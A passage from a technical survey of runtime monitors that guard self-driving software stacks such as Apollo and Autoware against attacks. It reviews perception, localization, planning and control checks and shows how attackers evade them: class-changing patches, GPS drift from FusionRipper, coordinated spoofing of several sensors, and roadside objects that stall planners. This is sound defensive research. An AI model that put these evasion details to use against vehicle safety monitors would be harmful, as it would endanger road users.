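In *ADoPT*, Cho, Cao and colleagues add a comparison over time. They estimate how each point moves between frames, shift the earlier points accordingly and overlay them on the current frame. A real object should then have points from both earlier and current frames, so a cluster with points from only the current frame is suspicious. However, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van would also have points from only the current frame, so a monitor that uses this rule needs a way to allow for previously hidden objects.

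### Objects that move unlike their class

An attacker can also change an object's detected class without changing its detected position. If the detector classifies the car ahead as a person, a self-driving car may brake hard on a motorway. This attack violates none of the speed limits in the previous checks.

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a monitor for this case. It uses a recurrent neural network, which processes a series one step at a time. For each frame, the network receives the position, height and width of an object's box in the camera image, but not the image itself. It estimates the object's class from the series of boxes, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if this class differs from the detector's. A person's box is usually tall, narrow and near the edge of the picture, and it changes differently from a car's.

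PercepGuard gave a false alarm for 5% of harmless objects on BDD100K, a collection of videos from real roads, and for 8% in CARLA. If ten objects were in view and errors were independent, a 5% rate would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

The network needed about five frames for a reliable decision. Man and colleagues convert this to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their videos ran at five frames a second, so five frames covered most of a second. Boxes change much less between frames at the faster rate, and the experiment did not show that five of those frames would be enough.

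The attacks used patches computed to make the detector classify a car as a person and added to the recorded videos. PercepGuard detected at least 99.6% of the attacks designed without regard to it. A second set of patches also changed the bounding boxes to resemble a person's. The largest of these patches measured 60 by 60 pixels in a 416 by 416 image, enough to cover most cars seen from behind. PercepGuard's detection rate fell to 85.7%.

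To make such attacks harder, the network can also receive the car's own speed and the object's relative speed. If the car is driving at motorway speed and the box ahead hardly changes in size, the object must be travelling just as fast and cannot be a pedestrian. In the CARLA simulator, this version detected 99.4% of the attacks on the camera. Man and colleagues present this as a rise from 86%, but they measured the 86% on the real videos, not in the simulator, so the extra inputs may not account for the whole difference.

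PercepGuard was also tested against real attacks, in which a screen or projector displayed patches on a moving vehicle. It detected 43 of 45, including attacks designed to evade it. These tests are stronger evidence than the recorded videos because they used real light and a real camera, but 45 attacks is a small sample.

Later tests by other researchers were less favourable:

- *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 attacked series of boxes made from BDD100K. It scored 0.781 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. A detector that found 99% of attacks with 5% false alarms would score about 0.97 on a balanced test set. The paper proposes a rival defence, which scored slightly higher, and notes that suitable test series were hard to make.
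- *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifts the boxes of real vehicles slightly, so that the stack predicts the wrong path for them. PercepGuard detected 4 of 400 attacked scenes. The vehicles kept their class and moved almost normally, so PercepGuard's rule still held.
- *FlyTrap* (2025) attacks camera systems that follow a single target. PercepGuard detected most attacks of the basic version but only 2.8% of a refined one, which is lower than its rate of false alarms on harmless road scenes. This test did not involve a driving stack.

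Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), some of whom had designed PercepGuard, propose in *VOGUES* to validate an object by its component parts. They say that evading this check takes perturbations 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on tracking. The attack in *FlyTrap* still caused more alarms from VOGUES than harmless tracking did. *FlyTrap* attributes this to the attack's imperfect control of the object detector.

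### Agreement between sensors

A camera records light from the scene, while LiDAR and radar send out their own signals and measure what returns. An attack that works on one sensor therefore often fails on the others. Many stacks already produce a separate object list for each sensor before combining the lists, so a monitor can compare them.

*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) presents such a monitor for a camera and a LiDAR. The monitor computes a region of interest around the car from the car's speed, steering angle and size, and ignores objects outside it. It then compares the class, distance, width and height of the remaining objects in the camera and LiDAR lists. Two objects match if the differences stay below thresholds that engineers set in a risk analysis. If both lists are empty, the monitor reports that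 they are consistent.

The sensors do not deliver their lists at the same moment, so the lists count as inconsistent only if an object is still unmatched after a timeout. A long timeout delays the alarm, while a short one causes false alarms when one sensor is slow. Schirmer and colleagues give a related rule for aircraft, which limits the offset between camera and LiDAR data to 100 milliseconds. At 15 m/s, that offset can cause an error of up to 1.5 metres, which the distance threshold has to allow for.

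Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor on a model car at one-eighth scale, which stood still in a laboratory:

| Scene | Detected by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden figure outside the region | LiDAR only | consistent |
| Wooden figure inside the region | LiDAR only | inconsistent |
| Traffic light inside the region | both | consistent |

All three results were as intended, but the tests included no attacks or moving objects, and three scenes are too few to estimate an error rate.

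The two lists in this test were also less independent than they appear. The ordinary object detector gave no distances, so Aslam and colleagues computed them for both lists from the LiDAR's point cloud. If an attacker falsified those distances, both lists could contain the same error. Both lists also came from the same type of neural network.

Real attacks on sensors are rare in this research. Abrar and Hariri (2023), in *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, aimed a wide laser beam at the depth camera of a 2.7-kilogram model car to interfere with its braking at obstacles. They recorded about 45,000 normal samples and 44,000 from the attack runs, with values such as obstacle distance, speed and turning rate. They used these samples to train programs to distinguish normal driving from the attack, whereas a contract has to work without examples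 of the attack. The published recordings could be used to test a contract against a real attack, although only on a very small vehicle.

### Working out which module is wrong

When two sensors disagree, the monitor can conclude only that at least one of them is wrong. In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021) worked out when a set of tests can identify the faulty module. They adapted a 1960s theory about processors that check one another.

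In their method, each module tests others, and each test passes or fails. There are four kinds of test:

- **Admissible input.** A module checks whether a value it receives is possible, such as an acceleration reading.
- **Agreement between modules.** The LiDAR's object list must match the camera's where their fields of view overlap.
- **Input against output.** A fusion module, which combines several sensors, compares its result with each measurement that went into it.
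- **Agreement over time.** Two successive GPS positions must be no further apart than the car can travel.

The theory assumes that a correct module always gives correct test results and that a faulty one may give any result. The second assumption also covers attacks, because a hijacked module could report whatever the attacker wants.

A system is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module, as long as no more than κ are faulty. With n modules, this requires three conditions:

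1. κ is at most (n − 1)/2, so that correct modules are in the majority.
2. At least κ other modules test each module.
3. For every whole number p from 0 to κ − 1, each group of n − 2κ + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

With two modules, κ is zero, but with three, the tests can identify one faulty module. Suppose the camera tests the LiDAR, the LiDAR tests the radar, and the radar tests the camera. If the camera is faulty, the radar's test of it fails, so either the camera or the radar must be wrong. But the LiDAR's test of the radar passes. If the radar were the only faulty module, the LiDAR would be correct and its test would have failed. The camera must therefore be at fault.

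Antonante and colleagues extend this to several moments in time and count each run of a module separately. In Apollo, they compared the object lists from the camera, LiDAR, radar and fusion module. With the tests they chose, the system was 1-diagnosable at a single moment and 2-diagnosable over two moments.

The gain is smaller than it seems when an attack persists, because a camera that is wrong at both moments already counts as two faults. If the camera's error carries over into the fusion module's output, there are four faults, and the guarantee no longer applies.

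The PerSyS monitor ran with Apollo in a simulator. In one scene, an overturned lorry blocked the car's lane, as in a real crash in Taiwan in 2020. Apollo failed to detect the lorry in 14 of the 20 runs that included one, and collided each time. PerSyS marked a disagreement as critical if it concerned the car's own lane.

| Scene | Critical alarms before a collision | Critical alarms without one | Average time left before impact |
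|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 100% | 0% | 4.17 s |
| Night | 99.42% | 0.58% | 3.65 s |
| Rain | 91.53% | 8.47% | 4.04 s |
| Traffic | 94.96% | 5.04% | 4.11 s |

These percentages are probably shares of the alarms, although Antonante and colleagues describe them as shares of cases or tests, because the first two columns add up to 100% in every row and there were only ten runs per scene. If so, they measure how often a critical alarm was right, but not how many failures PerSyS missed. In the rain, some alarms came from Apollo mistaking wet road for an obstacle, which is a real perception fault but would be a false alarm for an attack monitor.

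In a second experiment, on localization, Antonante and colleagues corrupted the GPS data for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time. PerSyS compared the GPS, the motion sensor and the combined position estimate, and one of its tests failed if the GPS and the estimate differed by more than a metre. PerSyS detected the fault every time. It correctly identified both the GPS and the estimate as faulty in 46.43% of cases when its tests covered two moments, but never when they covered only one. The corrupted GPS also made the estimate wrong, so there were two faults in a system that could identify only one.

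Detection needs only one failed test, which explains why it succeeded more often than identification. The computation took at most 5 milliseconds with up to 25 nodes, counting each run of a module as one node. All these experiments involved faults, so they do not measure how well PerSyS would detect an attacker who tried to keep every test within its limits. The assumption about correct modules may fail on the road. A camera that works normally cannot see far at night, so its test of a working LiDAR may fail.

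### Position and lane markings

Comparing GPS with the estimated position is little use if the estimate follows a spoofed GPS, because the two then agree and both are wrong. Self-driving software usually combines GPS with LiDAR and motion sensors to estimate position, partly to protect against spoofing. FusionRipper, an attack published by Junjie Shen and colleagues in 2020, defeats this protection when the other sources happen to be inaccurate, causing the estimate to follow the spoofed GPS.

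The attacker follows the car and transmits false satellite signals that shift the GPS position sideways by a constant distance, such as 0.5 metres. Once the car has drifted by more than about 0.3 metres, the attacker multiplies the offset every second by a factor such as 1.2. After ten seconds of this growth, the offset is about 3.1 metres.

*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo et al., 2023) proposes a defence called LD3, which compares the car's estimated position with the lane lines in the camera image. When an attack shifts the estimated position to one side, the controller steers the other way until the estimate is back in the middle of the lane. This moves the real car off centre, and the camera image shows the shift.

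LD3 expresses both sources as a distance from the lane centre. It gets one distance by looking up the estimated position on the map, and the other from the detected lane lines. If one line is missing, it can use the lane width from the map. The difference between the two distances is a residual, r. About 20 times a second, LD3 updates a running sum:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + |rᵢ| − b).

The constant b allows for ordinary error, and LD3 reports an attack when S exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose b is 0.3 metres and τ is 2. A harmless difference of 0.5 metres that lasts a quarter of a second raises S to about 1 and causes no alarm. If the same difference continues, S passes 2 at the eleventh update, after 0.55 seconds. An attacker who keeps the difference at 0.3 metres or less never triggers the alarm, but the car then stays close to the middle of its lane.

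The main test used recorded sensor data from real drives in the KAIST urban dataset. Shen and colleagues computed the effect of FusionRipper from many starting times, which gave 562 attacks with a success rate above 98%. The recorded cars had not left their lanes, so the researchers also had to compute what lane detection would have reported during each attack.

LD3 detected all 562 attacks and gave no false alarms in the same recordings without an attack. An adapted version of SAVIOR, which checks sensor data against a model of the vehicle's motion, did only slightly better than chance. However, the attacks came from only four recordings, and LD3's perfect score depends on suitable values for b and τ, which the researchers varied on the same data. Without an attack, the two distances never differed by more than 0.6 metres, but they might differ more in a longer test with worn markings or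 roadworks.

Shen and colleagues measure the detection delay by how far the car had drifted off centre. When LD3 detected an attack, the car was on average less than 0.5 metres off centre, and it had not touched a lane line in any case. The attacker's goal was to push the car 1.3 metres off centre on local roads and 1.9 metres on motorways.

After an alarm, the car brakes in its lane at 4 m/s². Meanwhile, LD3 combines the camera and localization estimates rather than relying on the camera alone, and gives less weight to whichever estimate has recently strayed further from the lane centre. In the motorway recording where errors grew fastest, over 75% of the attacks still reached their goal if the car simply braked. With the weighted combination, none did, and the car crossed a lane line before stopping in only 4 of the 562 attacks.

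LD3 also ran with Apollo in a simulator, where it detected every attack and gave no false alarms in four scenarios. The researchers then tested it on a real vehicle running Autoware, at 2 and 4 m/s in a lane they had marked in a car park. LD3 detected the attack when the vehicle was about 0.5 metres off centre and stopped it in its lane. Without LD3, someone had to press the emergency button. In both tests, the researchers added the error directly to the localization output instead of sending a false GPS signal.

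LD3 cannot work where there are no lane markings, and it switches itself off before junctions that the map shows as unmarked. A FusionRipper attacker can rarely exploit these gaps, because the attacker cannot choose when the car will drift. Only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal on unmarked road. An attack with better control over timing could exploit the gaps more often. LD3 also does not check the car's position along the road. A car ten metres behind its estimated position can be centred in its lane but will stop in the wrong place.

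### Attacks that reach several sensors

Cross-checks depend on at least one source being right. Man and colleagues measured how PercepGuard performs in CARLA when the attacker controls more of its inputs. They assumed the attacker knew the defence and could coordinate the false signals exactly.

| Inputs under attack | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.35% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 97.88% |
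| Camera and speed sensor | 85.26% |
| Camera, speed sensor and LiDAR | 72.74% |

The speed sensor matters more than the LiDAR here. The LiDAR provides relative speed, which can also be estimated from how quickly a box grows or shrinks, but the car's own speed is harder to infer from the boxes. An extra sensor therefore helps most when it supplies information the attacked sensors do not.

False data on one sensor can agree with true data on another. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly. If an attacker places false LiDAR points in the same direction as a real car but further away, the camera still shows a car in that direction. A check that compares class and direction would pass, and a check that compares distance would need a better estimate than a single camera usually provides.

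An attack on two sensors can even make the monitor identify the third as faulty. In the earlier example with three modules, suppose the attacker makes the camera and the LiDAR report the same false position. The LiDAR passes the camera's test, but the radar fails the LiDAR's test and the camera fails the radar's test. If the monitor assumes that only one module is faulty, it will conclude that it is the radar. A stack that then ignored the radar would lose its only correct source.

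LD3 has the same weakness. An attacker who falsified both the estimated position and the detected lane lines could make them agree, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this would bypass the defence. They consider it difficult in practice because the three practical attacks on lane detection they found all rely on patterns placed on the road beforehand. An attacker using FusionRipper cannot predict where the car will start to drift, and so would not know where to put them. This protection depends on a limitation of FusionRipper. An attacker who had taken over the software that publishes both the position and the lane lines would not need a pattern on the road or a GPS transmitter.

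## Checking planned trajectories against safety and traffic rules

Planning is easier to monitor than perception because all the information the monitor needs is in messages. The monitor reads the object list, the map, the car's estimated position and the planned trajectory, and checks whether the trajectory is acceptable given the other three.

The trajectory also covers the next several seconds, so the monitor can check a rule about the future as soon as the message arrives. The verdict applies to the plan, which the car may not follow.

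### What a contract can demand of a trajectory

A contract can set at least four kinds of requirements for a trajectory. In the formulas below, each point has a position p, speed v, acceleration a and curvature κ (one divided by the radius of the bend), and Δt is the time between points. The constants are illustrative.

| Demand | Formula | Other data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: starts at the car | distance(p₀, car) ≤ 0.5 m | estimated position |
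| Feasibility: positions match speeds | \|distance(pᵢ, pᵢ₊₁) − vᵢ·Δt\| ≤ 0.2 m | none |
| Feasibility: tyres can grip | √(a² + (v²κ)²) ≤ 9 m/s² | road surface |
| Distance | always (distance to each object ≥ 2 m) | object list, predicted paths |
| Law: speed limit | always (v ≤ limit at p) | map |
| Law: red light | always (red and stop line < 2 m and not turning right → eventually[0, 3] v < 0.5) | map, traffic light |
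| Progress | always (lane clear and no reason to wait → eventually[0, 10] v > 0.5) | object list, map, traffic light |

The grip rule combines braking and cornering because both use the same tyre grip. At 15 m/s in a bend with a 30-metre radius, cornering alone requires an acceleration of 7.5 m/s². If the plan also includes braking at 6 m/s², the vector sum is 9.6 m/s² and the car may slide.

Traffic law is harder to turn into formulas because legislators write for people. The red-light rule in the table is part of a formula for Chinese traffic law. Engineers added the 2 metres and the 3 seconds, which are not in the law, to make the rule precise. The formula can still allow behaviour that the law is meant to prevent. For example, a car that reaches the line at 7 m/s and stops five metres into the junction satisfies it. Researchers have nevertheless formalized many traffic rules. The survey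 *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites temporal-logic versions of the rules for motorways and junctions.

### A safe distance that depends on speed

A fixed minimum distance is too weak a rule in moving traffic. A plan that follows another car at 15 m/s with a three-metre gap stays more than two metres from that car's predicted position, but the cars will collide if the front car brakes hard.

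A better-known rule comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and called their model responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). It assumes a bad but plausible case. The car in front, at speed v_f, brakes at up to b_max. The car behind, at speed v_r, accelerates at up to a_max during a response time ρ and then brakes at b_min or more. The smallest safe gap is

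d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_max)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max),

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a_max = 2 m/s², b_min = 4.6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The gap must be at least 7.5 + 0.25 + 27.8 − 14.1 = 21.5 metres. If the vehicle in front is stationary, the last term is zero and the gap rises to 35.6 metres. The simpler braking rule used earlier, which ignores the response time, gave 25.5 metres for a stationary van. During the response time, the car can travel another 7.75 metres and accelerate to 16 m/s, which also increases its braking distance.

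A gap below d_min does not by itself violate RSS. If another driver cuts in, the gap shrinks through no fault of the planner. RSS calls this situation dangerous and requires a "proper response", which a monitor can check as

always ((always[0, ρ] gap < d_min) → b ≥ b_min at time ρ),

where b is the planned deceleration. Two further conditions limit acceleration during the response time and forbid a stationary car to set off while the gap is too small.

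Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always responds this way never hits the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule for cars going the same way and for cars driving toward each other. Because the rule treats each pair of cars separately, a monitor can work out an acceleration limit for each object and apply the strictest, which takes little computation.

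The choice of b_max is a compromise. With an infinite value, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and keep 35.6 metres away at 15 m/s, which would obstruct normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the value. An attacker driving the car in front has a reason to brake harder than b_max and might manage 9 m/s² on a dry road, which would make the gap in the example about 1.6 metres too short.

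*Vision Zero* (2019) describes RSS as originally a "safety seal" for a self-driving car's decisions, which is close to the role of a monitor. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) uses a related approach for adaptive cruise control. It computes a curve of speed against distance and enforces it on a controller assumed to be faulty. The check works the same way whether a bug or an attacker caused the violation, but an attacker could deliberately keep the car just inside the curve.

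### REDriver: changing the trajectory before control receives it

*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond safe distances and checks Apollo's planned trajectories against Chinese traffic law. It sits between planning and control and treats both as black boxes. If a trajectory breaks a rule or comes close to breaking one, REDriver changes it and passes the new version to control.

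In the paper's worked example, the car is travelling at 7 m/s and is 44 metres from a stop line. Apollo predicts that the traffic light will be yellow in two seconds and red in eight.

1. REDriver takes the planned trajectory and the predicted surroundings, and computes the rule's variables at each point. The distance to the stop line is 44 metres at the start, 19.2 after four seconds, 8.2 after six and −0.75 after eight. The car would be just over the line when the light turned red.
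2. It computes the robustness value of the whole plan, which is 0. REDriver counts this as a violation. It also acts on positive values below a threshold θ, because the predictions may be wrong. In the example, θ is 10.
3. It looks for the earliest point at which the value drops below θ. The plan scores 17.17 up to the fourth second and 6.15 up to the sixth, so REDriver picks the sixth.
4. It computes how much a small change in each variable would raise the value. The smallest-value and largest-value functions in STL are hard to differentiate, so it replaces them with smooth approximations. Here the speed has almost no effect, while the distances to the stop line and to the junction each have a gradient of 0.5.
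5. It divides the shortfall by the gradient, (10 − 6.15)/0.5 = 7.7, and moves the point for the sixth second back by 7.7 metres. The value at that point rises to 13.85. If a change made the value worse, REDriver would halve it until the value improved.
6. Control receives the new trajectory. A second module then checks commands that the trajectory does not contain, such as turning on the fog lights in fog.

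The repaired trajectory in this example has positions and speeds that don't match. REDriver leaves the point for the eighth second where it was, beyond the stop line. To get there from the new sixth-second point, the car would have to average 8.3 m/s, but the planned speeds at the two points are 5.1 and 3.9 m/s. Sun and colleagues accept such mismatches because avoiding them would require a full physical model of the car. Real trajectories have hundreds of points and Apollo keeps replacing them, so the next repair may correct the problem. A feasibility check should still run both before and after the repair.

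The tests used Apollo 6.0 and 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator, with scenarios that an earlier tool had built to make Apollo break the law. REDriver enforced seven of the 14 rules and sub-rules, where "enforced" means that more than half the runs passed. The simulator could not support tests of the other seven because, for example, its cars had no fog lights.

Sun and colleagues then ran Apollo 7.0 a hundred times at each of three junctions with traffic lights. The table gives the number of runs in which Apollo broke the law.

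| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, θ = 0 | REDriver, θ = 0.6 | REDriver, θ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 60 | 27 | 2 | 19 |
| Single-direction | 82 | 74 | 9 | 76 |
| T-junction | 55 | 59 | 45 | 61 |

How well REDriver works depends on its robustness threshold. With a threshold of zero, it often acts too late, and with a threshold of 1 or more, it changes plans that were fine, since many valid trajectories have a robustness value of exactly 1. REDriver helped little at the T-junction at any threshold, because Apollo often issued a separate stop command in the heavy traffic, and that command overrides the trajectory.

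Many of Apollo's violations at the other two junctions were failures to go at a green light. With θ at 0.6, the average journey time through the double-lined junction fell from 71 to 45 seconds.

Checking and repairing a trajectory took about 2 milliseconds on average and at most 12, which added 4 to 6% to Apollo's planning time. REDriver moved the trajectory by less than a metre on average. But *FixDrive* (2025), a later paper that presents a rival method based on multimodal language models, reports a traffic jam scenario at a junction where REDriver passed none of the runs, the same as Apollo alone.

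None of these tests included an attack, and Sun and colleagues assume that the sensor data is accurate. REDriver might detect a hijacked planner that sent a trajectory through a van on the object list, because it checks the plan from outside the planner. But it gets the predicted surroundings from Apollo's prediction module. An attacker who also controlled that module could make it predict that the van would drive away in time. A monitor for attacks would do better to compute its own predictions from the object list.

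It would also need a different rule for alarms. At the double-lined junction with θ at 0.6, REDriver changed about 32 trajectories in a 45-second drive. These were difficult scenarios, so ordinary driving should need fewer changes, but raising an alarm for each change would still produce too many alarms.

### A monitor for traffic lights

REDriver relies on traffic light information from the driving software it monitors. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) describes a monitor that makes its own measurements. The monitor finds traffic lights in the camera image and uses LiDAR points to measure their distance.

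The monitor's rules follow the Vienna Convention, under which a driver must stop at amber unless it is too late to stop safely. The monitor compares d, the car's distance to the stop line, with two limits. X_C is the shortest distance in which the car can stop safely, and X₀ is the longest distance from which it can still cross before the light turns red.

Take a car at 50 km/h that needs half a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s². It needs about 39 metres to stop. If amber lasts three seconds and the junction is 12 metres long, the car can clear it from at most 30 metres away. Between 30 and 39 metres it can do neither comfortably, and traffic engineers call this stretch the dilemma zone. The monitor has three rules:

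- If the light is red or amber and d = X_C, the car must start to brake gently.
- If the light changes from green to amber and X₀ < d < X_C, the car must make an emergency stop.
- If the light changes from green to amber and d ≤ X₀, the car must drive on.

The program for the first rule differs from its formula because measurements arrive at intervals, so d will almost never equal X_C exactly. The program instead tests whether d plus a small offset is at least X_C.

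Aniculaesei and Elhajji tested the monitor in the AirSim simulator. In 100 runs, a car approached a red light on a straight road at 30, 50 or 70 km/h, and it never broke the rules. The monitor reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds, under the 100-millisecond limit they took from earlier literature. At 50 km/h, the car travels 0.9 metres in 65 milliseconds. The researchers do not give separate results for cars in the dilemma zone.

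A second experiment consisted of one run at each of 27 distances between the car and the lights. The monitor detected every relevant light up to 76 metres away, measuring its distance to within 0.4 metres, and none beyond that. At 70 km/h, the car in the example above would need 73 metres to stop, only 3 metres less than the detection range, which Aniculaesei and Elhajji consider ample.

Close to the junction, the monitor also misclassified traffic lights for other lanes as applying to the car's lane. It did this with one or two lights at 20 to 25 metres and three or four at under 10 metres. On a real street, this could cause unnecessary braking.

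These results provide little evidence about attacks. There was no attacker, and manual driving replaced the self-driving software, so the monitor did not supervise a real planner. The monitor's separate measurements would help if someone altered the traffic-light message inside the software stack, but not if someone placed a false light in the street, because the monitor's camera would record it too.

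### Harmless objects that stop the car

Most of the rules so far penalize driving too boldly. An attacker may instead want the car to be too cautious, so that it blocks a road or never reaches its destination. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can cause such overcaution with ordinary objects in harmless places, without touching the software or the sensors.

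Apollo 5.0 kept 0.4 metres clear of every stationary object, even one outside the lane. With a cardboard box just beyond each edge of a lane 2.7 metres wide, this left 2.7 − 0.8 = 1.9 metres for the car. Apollo used a car width of 2.11 metres, so it treated the lane as blocked and stopped, although the lane was empty.

Autoware used a larger margin of 1.2 metres. In a simulation with two boxes at the roadside, it stopped about 10 metres before them and had not moved half an hour later. The researchers also drove a real car manually through a marked lane in a car park, between a cardboard box and a bin, and fed the recorded sensor data to Autoware. The planner returned a stop decision for every frame, although it was not controlling the car.

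Two other attacks worked on Apollo in simulation. In one, Apollo waited at a junction with stop signs for two parked bicycles, as if they had arrived first and had priority. In the other, Apollo abandoned a change into an empty lane because it mistakenly placed a car following close behind it in that lane.

Wan and colleagues found nine such flaws in Apollo 3.0 and 5.0 and a then-current version of Autoware. Seven could stop the car permanently. One flaw was probably a programming mistake, but the other eight came from cautious margins or cautious guesses about what other road users would do. These eight are hard to fix, because a smaller margin might cause a collision elsewhere.

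They found the flaws with PlanFuzz, a program that tests planners before deployment. To recognize a needless stop, PlanFuzz uses planning invariants. Each one names a driving scenario, sets conditions on the surrounding objects and states what the planner should still do. For following a lane, the invariant is roughly

If every stationary object is off the road, every vehicle is either following behind or irrelevant to the car's path, and every pedestrian is off the road and staying there, then the car should not stop.

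PlanFuzz starts from a recorded simulation in which the car drives normally. It adds objects at random, moves any that break the conditions to the nearest permitted place, and runs the planner. It also measures how close the planner's code came to a decision to stop, and creates the next set of objects from the additions that came closest. It took an average of 46 seconds to find each flaw from a suitable starting point. A general-purpose testing tool found none of them in 24 hours.

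### Planning invariants on the road

Wan and colleagues did not check the invariants while the vehicle was driving, but in principle a monitor could. It would need the object list, the map and the trajectory, in which a stop appears as a speed of zero. It would not need the planner's source code, which PlanFuzz requires only for its search. REDriver already makes a similar check at junctions, where it treats failing to go on a green light as a violation.

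The condition on the left of the arrow is hard to specify. In PlanFuzz, the car was driving normally before the program added its objects, so those objects must have caused the stop. On the road, a car may also stop for a police officer, an approaching ambulance or the end of its route. The invariant would have to list every such reason, and each one left out would cause false alarms.

Position errors add to the problem. PlanFuzz uses the exact positions of the objects it creates, but perception might place a box 20 centimetres inside the lane when it is really outside. The invariant would then not apply, and the monitor would miss the attack. If perception instead placed a box outside the lane when it was really inside, the monitor would flag a justified stop.

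Running a second copy of the planner on an object list without the off-road objects could help find the cause of a stop. If the copy drives on, those objects caused the stop. This method borrows PlanFuzz's comparison and doesn't need a complete list of reasons to wait, but it would roughly double the planning work, and none of the studies described here tested it. Wan and colleagues suggest another approach for future work, looking for suspicious patterns in how roadside objects are placed.

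Time limits are also a compromise. With the ten-second limit in the earlier table, a monitor could detect a car that will not move again, but an emergency stop on a motorway exit would be over before the monitor raised an alarm.

A violation would also be hard to interpret. In the cardboard-box attack, the object list is correct and the planner runs as its developers wrote it. The assumption holds and the guarantee fails, so under the contract, the fault is correctly assigned to the planner. But an engineer who searched the planner for malicious code would find none.

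### A correct response to a false object list

Like the earlier braking rule, every distance and progress rule in this section depends on the planner's input. If an attacker removes the van from the object list, RSS requires no braking, a trajectory through the van satisfies the contract, and REDriver does not repair it.

An attacker who adds an object can even make the rule penalize a planner that behaves sensibly. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 15 m/s when a false stationary car appears 20 metres ahead. RSS requires a gap of 35.6 metres, so the planner must brake at 4.6 m/s² or more after half a second. If it brakes, it satisfies the contract and the attack succeeds. If it recognizes the object as false and drives on, the monitor reports a violation.

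Programs that change the trajectory can also make it more dangerous if their information about the surroundings is wrong. When Apollo hesitated at green lights in simulation, REDriver made it drive on, which was an improvement because the information about its surroundings was correct. If an attacker had removed a pedestrian from the object list, the same rule could send the car into the junction.

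The feasibility rules and the speed limit do not depend on the object list, so they still work, but a smooth and legal trajectory can end in a collision. A monitor can do somewhat better with a second source, such as the non-ground laser points that Autoware's planner also receives. A contract could require the trajectory to avoid any dense group of these points, including one left by a van missing from the object list. To hide the van, the attacker would have to alter both messages or corrupt the point cloud before perception receives it, as Hong and colleagues did when they set the point cloud's height to zero.

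## Checking control commands against the vehicle's motion

A safe trajectory helps only if the car follows it. A hijacked controller may steer the car off it, or a forged message on the CAN bus may replace a correct command.

A monitor needs one contract to detect a hijacked controller and another to detect forged messages to the steering motor. The command contract requires every command to fit the trajectory that the controller received. If the controller is hijacked, the car still carries out the wrong commands, so only this contract fails. The motion contract requires the car to move as physics predicts from the controller's command. If someone forges the message to the steering motor, only the motion contract fails.

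### The kinematic bicycle model

Both contracts need a formula that links steering to motion. A common choice is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one steered wheel and the two rear wheels into one fixed wheel. The car's state consists of its position (X, Y), its heading ψ and its speed v. The command consists of a steering angle δ and an acceleration a. With L as the wheelbase, the distance between the axles, the state changes at these rates:

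X′ = v·cos ψ
Y′ = v·sin ψ
ψ′ = (v/L)·tan δ
v′ = a

The yaw rate, ψ′, is the rate at which the heading changes. If a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres travels at 15 m/s with a steering angle of 0.05 radians (just under 3 degrees), its predicted yaw rate is (15/2.8)·tan 0.05 ≈ 0.268 rad/s, or about 15 degrees a second. The car follows a circle with a radius of 56 metres.

"Kinematic" means the model describes geometry and ignores forces. It assumes the wheels roll exactly where they point. In a fast bend the tyres slip sideways, and most cars turn somewhat less than the model predicts. The car in the example has a sideways acceleration of 15 × 0.268 ≈ 4 m/s², which is enough for slip to matter.

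### Comparing the command with the trajectory

A monitor can work out for itself which steering angle the trajectory calls for. One of Autoware's steering methods, pure pursuit, picks a target point on the trajectory some way ahead and steers along a circular arc toward it. If the target is x metres ahead of the car and y metres to the left, the arc has a curvature of

k = 2y/(x² + y²),

and the steering angle is arctan(L·k). For a target 15 metres away in a straight line and 2 metres to the left, k is 4/225 ≈ 0.0178 per metre, which gives the steering angle of 0.05 radians used above.

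The monitor cannot demand exactly this angle. It may pick a slightly different target from the controller's, and Autoware's other steering method uses a different calculation. The contract therefore needs a tolerance, and Ishii's study of the Autoware controller contains a precise one. With ε as the permitted position error, it requires

|k(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε,

so the car's arc has to pass close to the target. If ε is 0.2 metres, the steering angle in the example must lie between 0.045 and 0.055 radians. If a hijacked controller drove straight on, k would be zero and the left side would be 2 metres, ten times the limit.

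Ishii's conditions also cover speed. If the car is too fast for the target, the distance it covers during the next control step, plus the distance it then needs to slow down, must fit into the distance that remains. On a straight road this means

v·T + ½·a·T² + ((v + a·T)² − v_h²)/(2B) + ε ≤ x,

where T is the length of a control step, v_h the highest permitted speed at the target and B the strongest permitted braking. Ishii used 0.03 seconds for T and 1.5 m/s² for B. Suppose the car is holding 15 m/s and the target speed is 10 m/s with a tolerance of 0.8. The condition then fails once the target is less than about 37 metres away.

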